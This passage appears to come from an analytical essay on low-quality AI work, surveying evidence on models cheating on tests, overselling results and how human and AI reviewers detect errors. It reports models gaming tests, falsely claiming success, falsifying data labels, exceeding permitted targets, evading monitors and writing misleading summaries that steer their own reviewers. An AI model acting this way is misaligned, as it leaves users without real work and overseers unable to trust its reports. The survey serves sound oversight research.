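The newer model cheated less in every comparison. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic had been trying to reduce cheating, found the model's 20% rate somewhat alarming, and described it as similar to the rates of earlier models. But it was little more than half the rate of Opus 4.6 under the same instruction. Bowkis and colleagues, however, report a 45% rate for Opus 4.7, which was released shortly after Mythos Preview was announced. That is no better than the rate for Opus 4.6 without the instruction.

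The 29% figure for GPT-5.5 comes from the testing organisation Apollo Research. It was a significant increase on an earlier model, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. Apollo counted false claims of success, whereas Anthropic counted attempts to cheat. A model can cheat openly, or fail without cheating and then claim success, so the 45% and 29% figures do not show which company's model was more honest.

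According to Forkast, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than in any public model it had previously evaluated. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. A developer that counted every apparent success as real would have overestimated the time horizon about 25-fold.

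Results for later models are much better, but they come from different tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 summarized its programming work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. This is the most relevant of these figures to slop because it measures how models describe their own work to people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models given difficult or impossible tasks could go beyond the target they were permitted to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That test measures whether a model respects limits, so a model could pass it and still claim to have finished work it had not done.

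### What falling rates can show

A tester can count only the cheating that the test detects, so a lower rate may mean that training has removed the behaviour or made it harder to detect. In the example with 20 obvious errors, the checks find about 20.5 errors per 100 outputs before training. Afterwards they find 2.0 if training removes 19 obvious errors, and 2.9 if 15% of those 19 return in a form that is harder to detect. Both results look like a large improvement, but undetected errors fall by almost half in the first case and don't fall at all in the second.

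Discovering cheating can therefore be good news. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes the view that OpenAI's reports of cheating and concealment are reassuring because they suggest OpenAI would catch more dangerous behaviour, partly because the model misbehaved so openly. But the article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that it had.

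OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI found the model less likely to break safety rules overall, but warned that not observing failures does not show that it is reliable in other settings.

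*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that flags at severity levels 1 and 2 were almost exactly as common for Astra as for its predecessor. It argues that this pattern is hard to explain unless OpenAI had trained away particular faults one by one without fixing their common cause. But a developer that focused on the most serious faults and really fixed them could produce the same pattern. The article also mentions that Apollo caught Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task. That rate is low, but false labels could easily corrupt the results of a real experiment without anyone noticing.

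Greenblatt also argues that companies keep adjusting their training until scores on their existing measures improve, and that those measures may cover typical use better than long, unsupervised work. Misbehaviour is also most common near the limit of a model's ability, so a newer model may behave well on last year's tasks and still cut corners on harder ones.

### Greenblatt's forecasts

In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that the faults described in the post would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least would no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would almost completely disappear. These forecasts apply to tasks as difficult for the new models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt was more confident that models would stop giving up early than that they would stop overselling their work.

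Greenblatt also thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, and expected subtler versions on some easier ones. The post calls the resulting situation "Slopolis", in which highly capable models do poor work that looks good wherever experts struggle to judge it. The models may not detect that the work is poor. In early 2025, Greenblatt had expected "Hackistan", where models cheat blatantly and people usually find out afterwards but struggle to stop it. By 2026, Greenblatt thought Slopolis was the more likely outcome by the time AI could fully automate its own development. Greenblatt is more hopeful than Wentworth that some people inside AI companies would notice the problem, but thinks the companies have reasons not to look for it.

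Some of the improvement came quickly. A commenter who had access to Opus 4.7 a few days after the post confirmed that it was less prone to solving only part of a problem. The same commenter had heard from one of Anthropic's suppliers of training tasks that, at least a month before the post, the company had issued new rules to prevent some of the behaviour Greenblatt described. The company changed what training rewarded and the fault became less common, as would happen if training had removed it.

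The later results for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra also favour the 70% forecast, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating counts against a smooth decline. The year does not end until April 2027, and none of the published tests reproduces the long, difficult projects that Greenblatt based the forecast on.

The prediction about very hard-to-check work is harder to test, because impossible tasks and counts of dishonest summaries only cover failures that somebody can recognise. Wei Dai, another commenter, added that removing models' drive to look successful might not be enough. Even without it, they could try their best at hard alignment problems and still produce wrong solutions that look right to both people and the models themselves.

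## What human experts catch and miss

Wei Dai worries about wrong solutions that look right to everyone, which raises the question of how much human experts can detect. They miss many errors only because they are in a hurry. Strictly defined, the evaluator gap covers only the errors that a competent reviewer would miss even with enough time.

To separate the two, let d(t) be the share of consequential errors that such a reviewer finds in t hours, with access to the code, data and logs. This share rises with time and levels off at some ceiling, c. The miss rate is then

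1 − d(t) = [c − d(t)] + (1 − c),

where c − d(t) is the share missed for lack of time and 1 − c is the evaluator gap.

Suppose reviewers find 35% of the errors in two hours and 80% in a week, and further weeks add nothing. Of the 65% they miss in two hours, 45 points are due to lack of time, and the other 20 are the evaluator gap, the errors they would miss however long they had. If reviewers find only 25% of a newer model's errors in two hours but still reach 80% eventually, they need more time, but the gap is still 20 points. If they never get past 60%, the gap has doubled to 40 points, and extra time won't close it.

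"Enough time" needs a limit, because a reviewer with unlimited time could learn a new field or redo the whole project. A sensible limit is the time an expert would need to do the work from scratch, since past that point it would be faster to do the work without AI.

### When checking is easier than producing

Some work takes far less effort to check than to produce. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the solver gets a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must make each letter true or false so that every condition is met. With 30 letters there are about a billion combinations. But anyone can check a proposed answer by reading down the list, and one unmet condition proves it wrong.

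A proof in short steps is similar, because a reader can check each step without knowing how the author thought of it. A program with a full set of tests is even easier to check, because a computer does it, but full sets of tests are rare. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised programming benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that reviewers had flagged as possibly faulty. They withdrew 73 because of problems with the tests or the test environment, most often insufficient tests.

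Stricter tests can still pass wrong code and reject correct code. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 90 AI-written patches (small code changes) for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's own tests, and 30 had also passed a stricter set. Three of those 30 were wrong, because they failed on inputs that none of the tests covered. The stricter tests also rejected eight correct patches, seven of them for differing from the official solution in details the task hadn't specified.

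Judging whether an experiment supports a broad conclusion is much harder. Suppose a paper concludes from three honesty tests that a training method makes models more honest. The code and numbers may be correct, but the conclusion covers many situations that nobody tested. To check the conclusion, a reviewer has to think of another explanation for the results and work out which experiment would rule it out. That takes much the same skill as designing a good study. *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats empirical research as harder to evaluate than "number-go-up" tasks, where the aim is to raise a score. It treats conceptual research as harder still, because often the only way to check it is for people to think about it.

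### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

OpenAI researchers made some of the first measurements of what people overlook in the work of language models. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique of the flaw. In one example, a model was asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, which becomes clear at the end, when the king is named as "Minecraft Steve".

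People who received the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. People could evidently recognise the extra flaws but missed them without help, so these flaws were not part of the evaluator gap. Many mistakes in published AI papers were also outside the gap. Peer reviewers had missed them, but experts confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues showed them.

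Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that a model can detect but not explain. They compared how well a model's yes-or-no judgements picked out flawed answers with how well its written critiques did. If the judgements are better, the model has information about the flaws that its critiques leave out. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that critiques were catching up with judgements. A human reviewer who gets only a warning has to find the fault alone, and may reasonably ignore the warning if they can't.

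In the same study, larger models' answers were harder to critique, which is an early hint of a widening gap, although the models' ability to criticise their own work kept pace. But the answers were short summaries written by 2022 models, and a patient reader could have checked each one against the original text.

### Journal reviewers

Experiments on journal reviewers give a baseline for how much experts miss in work done by people. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors experimenters planted in a manuscript. Reviewers of the same paper also agree only weakly with each other.

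Training does not help reviewers much. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to one of two kinds of training or to none. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers in the trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained ones 109, a difference too small to count as an effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, more recently reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

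A low catch rate after two hours is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers could find at best. If each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers together will find 70% of the errors and six will find 91%. Real panels do worse because some errors are hard for everyone. Still, the experimenters understood the planted errors well enough to invent them, so most of the misses were probably due to limited time and attention. Any claim that experts are failing to keep up with AI has to account for how many errors they already missed in work by people.

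### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The best evidence on how experts judge AI research concerns ideas. Stanford researchers asked experts to rate proposals for research on language models without knowing who had written them. Proposals from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, were rated higher than those from human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. The study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A panel of 58 experts, again without knowing each idea's source, reviewed the papers and code, spending an average of 52.5 minutes on each review.

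| Rating (out of 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Ratings of the AI ideas fell on every measure, while ratings of the human ideas barely changed except for the overall score. The AI ideas ended up slightly below the human ones, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that experts had overrated the AI's proposals much more than the human ones. For AI ideas, the experts' excitement beforehand had a moderate negative correlation with their excitement afterwards.

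Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that everything depended on the experiments. Reviewers of the finished projects noticed missing comparisons with established methods, unusual measures of success and high computing costs. Some of these weaknesses were arguably visible in the proposals, so a more careful reading might have found them. But no amount of reading could have established whether an untried method worked before somebody ran the experiment.

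Changes made to the proposals during the projects explain only a little of the drop. Six of the AI proposals called for human evaluation, often by experts or native speakers, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One of these proposals had impressed a reviewer because it planned to use native speakers. The result held when Si and colleagues left out these six projects. But all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and all the AI ideas came from a single model, so the study cannot show whether newer models' proposals are easier or harder to judge.

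Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found that reviewers of finished work also do better when they have the code and logs, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) measures the improvement. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits also used records of how the system had done the work.

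### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a more direct comparison between an automatic check and human judgement. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, counts a patch as correct if it passes a set of tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or an AI. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were.

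The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the same projects had adopted, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. The models' adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

Many of the rejections were for untidy code or failure to follow the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke something else or did not solve the problem. *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a case in between, where a contributor's change worked but altered an interface that other programs relied on. The reviewer suggested adding an optional setting instead. Tests of whether the new feature works cannot detect this kind of fault.

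METR also found what it calls weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing. Across the five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the trend went the other way.

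The maintainers found faults that the tests had missed, so human experts were still the better check for patches of this size (the human versions changed about 17 lines on average). The AI models had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets to respond to comments.

### Less review without more reversals

The strongest evidence that hidden errors are not increasing comes from a software company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer doubled within ten months of the order, and by the end of the study AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

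Human review did not keep up with the number of changes, which tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers took over much of the reviewing that people no longer did.

If many serious errors in AI-written changes had been getting past these overworked reviewers, the company should have had to reverse more changes. Instead, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results come from a large body of real work and are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

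Reversals are an imperfect measure of error, however, because an error leads to a reversal only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 10% of changes contain a defect, half of the defects are found during the study, and developers deal with a fifth of those by reversing the change. Reversals then make up 1% of all changes. If the share of defective changes rises to 15% but only a third of the defects are found, perhaps because review is less thorough, the figure is still 1%.

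He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, failures in service and code that will be hard to maintain. They also found that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones made by AI. Serious errors are also easier to notice in software than in most research, because customers tend to run into them when they use the product, whereas a false conclusion can sit in a paper for years without causing an obvious failure.

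Human review of code has also become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes, so reviewers were paying less attention to both. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

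These are failures of attention, which lower d(t) and so raise residual error, but they are not evidence about the ceiling. A company could reverse them by hiring reviewers or slowing down.

### Whether people can still check the leading models

In late 2025 Evan Hubinger argued that the ceiling had not yet become a problem for AI safety. When people can read the record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, developers can find faults, fix them and check again. He thought current models were "still safely in the regime" where this works. Some records were so long that help from another model was useful, but people could still understand everything in them. Hubinger expected this to change once models are more capable than their overseers, because their actions may then be too complicated to follow and their mistakes too subtle to notice. He was writing more about misbehaviour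 than bad research, but the distinction between work that is long and work that is hard to understand applies to both.

Jan Leike took the same view in January 2026. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an essay from March 2026, was less confident. It suggested that AI had arguably passed the level where reliable human supervision alone could keep it safe, though its alignment was still improving.

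Results from later in 2026 mostly fit Hubinger's description. Expert referees could explain what was wrong with the failed solutions in First Proof's June test. METR's staff easily rejected the tests that AI models designed for them, Newsroom America reported in November. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, but running short of tasks that models fail is different from being unable to tell whether they have failed.

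All of this evidence is limited because experts can report only the errors they find. Lean partly solves this problem in mathematics, but even there the volume of material to check has become a serious obstacle. An expert could probably understand any single line of the definitions that Axiom needed for its theorem on finite simple groups. But if checking takes longer than doing the work from scratch, or longer than anyone is willing to spend, errors remain in the accepted work just as they would if no one could understand them.

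### Where the gap has widened

To test directly whether experts with plenty of time can catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, a study would have the same experts look for errors in the work of successive models, then use a better check to count the errors they missed. Mathematics would suit this test because referees could judge written proofs and Lean could check which were sound. None of the studies of human reviewers described here has this design.

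The most relevant results concern short programs and questions with known answers. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, people caught a smaller share of the model's errors after it was trained, but they had only three to ten minutes for each item. METR's study compared test results with maintainers' judgments, and the gap between them may have widened. The clearest trend, the decline in code review, is in how much people check code rather than how well they spot errors.

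Si and colleagues measured a large gap between what experts expected from research ideas and what the experiments delivered, but only for one model at one time. A widening gap for broad conclusions and conceptual arguments is still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues expect it partly because AI errors may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers have learned to look for. AISI, the institute where they work, has since used 25 interviews with experts to identify plausible ways oversight of AI could get worse, but interviews cannot measure how much of this has already happened.

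## What AI reviewers catch and miss

People miss many errors because they don't have time to check everything, but an AI reviewer can read every line of a paper as many times as someone will pay for. If AI reviewers get better at finding errors as fast as other models get better at producing convincing work, the evaluator gap stays closed.

In the earlier example, the checks caught 90% of an older model's errors but only 40% of a newer model's. To restore the old catch rate, an AI reviewer would have to find 50 of the 60 errors in every 100 that the checks now miss. Most of the errors it flagged would have to be real, or people would stop acting on its reports. It would also need different blind spots from the model that did the work, and it would have to judge the work itself instead of that model's description of it.

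### Finding errors in code and papers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI tested an early AI reviewer of computer code. It paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point them out. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked from its reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and reported fewer that did not exist.

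Whole papers were much harder. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors, all acknowledged by the papers' own authors and serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a listed one. It did best on equations and proofs, and found none of the duplicated figures even in four attempts.

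Newer systems find far more. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) when it read each paper once. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones and then combines the reports. In one paper, Gemini alone accepted a false claim about maps between spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

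These scores cannot be compared with o3's 21.1%, because this part of SPOT suits language models best and the new grader counted an error as found even if it was described in different words. Comparing 16 with 26 is fairer because the model, papers and grader were the same.

Google also used an earlier version of PAT to review more than 4,700 papers for their authors before the deadlines of two 2026 conferences, STOC and the machine-learning conference ICML. In a survey answered by 124 STOC authors and 733 ICML authors, 11.6% of the STOC group and 35.4% of the ICML group said that PAT had exposed a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who had a good experience may have been more likely to answer, but finding even a few dozen such errors would be useful, because conference referees seldom check proofs in full.

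### The cost of false alarms

Somebody has to investigate each alarm, so a reviewer with low precision wastes people's time. At 6.1% precision, people would have to investigate about 16 alarms to find one listed error. If each alarm took 20 minutes, finding one error would take five and a half hours. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built from GPT-5 had a precision of 83.2%, which would reduce that time to 24 minutes.

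| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o3, on all of SPOT (2025) | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 checker, on AI papers (2025) | 60% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 29 SPOT errors (2026) | 55.2% | not reported |
| PAT, on the same 29 errors (2026) | 89.7% | not reported |

Part of the difference between 6.1% and 83.2% comes from the scoring. SPOT counted an alarm as false unless it matched an error on the list. Son and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the papers contained other real errors, but Bianchi and colleagues found several in a typical AI paper, so o3's true score may be higher. Bianchi and colleagues judged their GPT-5 checker's alarms themselves and accepted any real mistake, however small. They used papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially substantive. The checker's design probably also raised its score, because a second copy of GPT-5 reviewed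 each alarm and discarded those it classified as wrong.

Good precision makes it practical to check large numbers of papers. The GPT-5 checker flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper from 2021 and 5.9 per paper from 2025. The average also rose between those years when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices cannot fully explain the increase. The study does not show whether AI-assisted writing contributed to it.

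Recall alone can be a meaningless measure of an AI reviewer, because a model that flags almost every paper misses few flawed ones. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that when smaller open models were asked whether journal articles contained "clear errors", one of them, Gemma 3 27B, answered yes for almost every article. Its flags therefore don't help a reader tell flawed papers from sound ones.

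Running a reviewer many times raises recall but lowers precision. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run, with a 10% chance that one of them is a critical error in the paper. Ten runs produce about 100 alarms, of which one, on average, is a critical error. To limit this, PAT merges duplicate reports and uses web searches to catch invented theorems and papers. Still, only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors said that its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

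A reviewer's precision also falls as the work it reviews gets better. Suppose a reviewer objects to 90% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones. If an older model makes 1,000 claims and 100 are wrong, the reviewer makes 90 correct objections and 45 mistaken ones, a precision of 67%. If only 10 of a newer model's 1,000 claims are wrong, the reviewer makes 9 correct objections and about 50 mistaken ones, a precision of 15%. The reviewer is as good as before, but people have to check 59 objections to find 9 errors. To keep its precision at 67%, the reviewer would have to object to correct claims less than a tenth as often.

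### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Several reviewers can make up for one another's misses, but only if they miss different errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all miss the same errors, the chance stays at 30%.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models err together. For two reviewers that each miss a share p of the errors, it reduces to

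share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 30%, two independent reviewers (ρ = 0) both miss 9% of errors. At a correlation of 0.56, they both miss 21%, so the second reviewer is worth less than half as much.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models chose the better of two answers in 400 test cases, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model. The researchers estimated that the three models together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

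Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, but they were much less accurate. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the panel of three.

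Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one of their two methods, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly under the other method. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would gain more by choosing accurate reviewers than by choosing ones from different families.

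Voting can discard knowledge that one of the models has. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A developer who investigated every objection instead of taking a vote would lose less of this knowledge but face more false alarms.

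Two studies from 2025 suggest that shared errors become more common as models improve, which matters for the future of slop. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, although random choices would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy.

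Question difficulty explained little of the trend in Goel and colleagues' data, and allowing for it hardly changed the correlation between leading models on Hossain and colleagues' main test. This is evidence against the objection that good models fail only on the hardest questions, where everyone fails. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain more. If a key is wrong in 4% of cases, excellent models will all appear to make the same error in those cases.

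None of these experiments used research papers. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the AI systems together found many planted errors that the best single system missed. But they all missed some of the same omissions, which suggests a shared blind spot.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Running the same model again is easier than finding an independent reviewer, but it helps only with errors that vary between runs. If a model has a 30% chance of answering any question wrongly, independently on each run, the majority answer is wrong 16% of the time with five runs and 5% with 15. If the model instead gets the same 30% of questions wrong in the same way every time, the majority answer to those questions is wrong however many times it runs.

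The SPOT results suggest that AI reviewers' misses are partly random and partly systematic. In a single run, o3 found 18.4% of the errors. If it had been equally likely to find every error in each run, four runs would together have found about 56%. They found 37.8%, so repetition helped a lot, but some errors were evidently much harder for o3 to find than others.

A study by researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, known as the "Hot Mess" paper, suggests that repetition may help most on hard tasks. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

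error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same between attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes are completely random.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (inconsistency between attempts) rather than bias (systematic error). Harder tasks tend to need more reasoning, so failures on them were less systematic. Even on a single question, a model's longer attempts were more incoherent than its shorter ones. Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Averaging up to 32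 answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias.

This may be compatible with the finding that better models share more errors, because Hägele and colleagues compared a model's answers across runs, whereas Kim and Goel compared different models. A model's answers to a hard question may vary from run to run, and the mistakes it repeats may still be ones that other models also make.

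Posts on the forum LessWrong criticized the paper. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that its definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, still expects measurements of this kind to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggested that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look justified, in which case the variation would come from the questions rather than the models. The cause matters little to someone looking for errors, because asking the same question repeatedly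 reveals the variation either way.

The result is hard to apply to research because the tasks had definite answers or tests. Two reports on an open question will differ in many ways even if both are sound, so a difference between them is a weak sign of error. Hägele and colleagues also worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias will account for most of the error as models improve, because other sources of error shrink and bias does not. Training models to do research by rewarding human approval is a likely example. Repetition would then help least with the persuasive errors that pessimists fear.

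Contradictions can still reveal some errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues ask models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without an answer key. In their experiments, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. In the remaining cases, models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Those answers are consistent with each other, so this method can't distinguish them from correct ones.

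### Misleading write-ups

A reviewer may also miss a fault because the model that did the work described that work misleadingly. Ryan Greenblatt often had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 review another's work, and reported in his post for Redwood Research that the results were usually mostly accurate. On fairly simple projects, a reviewer judged the work reasonably well if Greenblatt told it not to trust the existing descriptions.

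On harder projects, write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a model had achieved something when it had not. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers missed cheating much more often when nobody had told them to look for it. They also tended to accept excuses, such as the claim that an unfinished part was a documented limitation or future work. When a model started its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that produced a less critical review.

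AI reviewers' ratings could be unrelated to real progress, partly because runs that involved cheating made less real progress but looked better. A developer who ran a project ten times and kept the version with the best AI review might be selecting for cheating.

Greenblatt tried to fix specific problems with tailored instructions and extra rounds of review, and roughly estimated that these resolved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one. The fixes relied on Greenblatt's judgement of what was going wrong, and a general-purpose fix would probably have done worse. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less well when the system doing the work had used regular AI reviews to decide what to do next. This resembles training against a checker, although no training took place.

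Anthropic has since replaced both models, and nobody knows how often such write-ups mislead the AI reviewers of late 2026. A developer can partly fix the problem simply by giving the reviewer the code and logs instead of the summary. Such records made the audits in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* much more accurate.

### Debate and other help for weaker judges

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help weaker evaluators judge the work of stronger systems. CriticGPT was one attempt. In another method, debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge only needs to check the points on which the debaters disagree. Researchers hope that a false step is easier to expose than to defend.

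In early experiments, debate showed some promise in helping people answer questions about a text. But McAleese and colleagues point out that most of this work used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The answer was in the story, so a debater could settle a dispute by quoting from it. When the dispute is about what an experiment implies, there is no such passage to quote. Debate also relies on at least one debater noticing the flaw, so if both have the same blind spot, the judge never hears about it.

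Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker model's answers to teach a stronger one, in the hope that the student will do better than its teacher. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training, and their teachers averaged 79.2%. After training on the teachers' answers, the students reached 82.5%, so they had not simply copied the teachers' mistakes. Training on correct answers would have taken them to 86.3%.

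The students gained more when their errors differed from the teachers', so the method may become less effective if models' errors grow more alike. The "weak" teachers were smaller models, but they had been trained specifically for each task and were more accurate than the students at the start. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about teachers that understand a task less well than their students.

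Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A research reviewer with the same weakness would accept the errors it shared with the model under review and object to insights beyond its own ability. These graders compared only final answers. A real reviewer can do better, because it can read the argument and may recognise a good proof that it could not have found.

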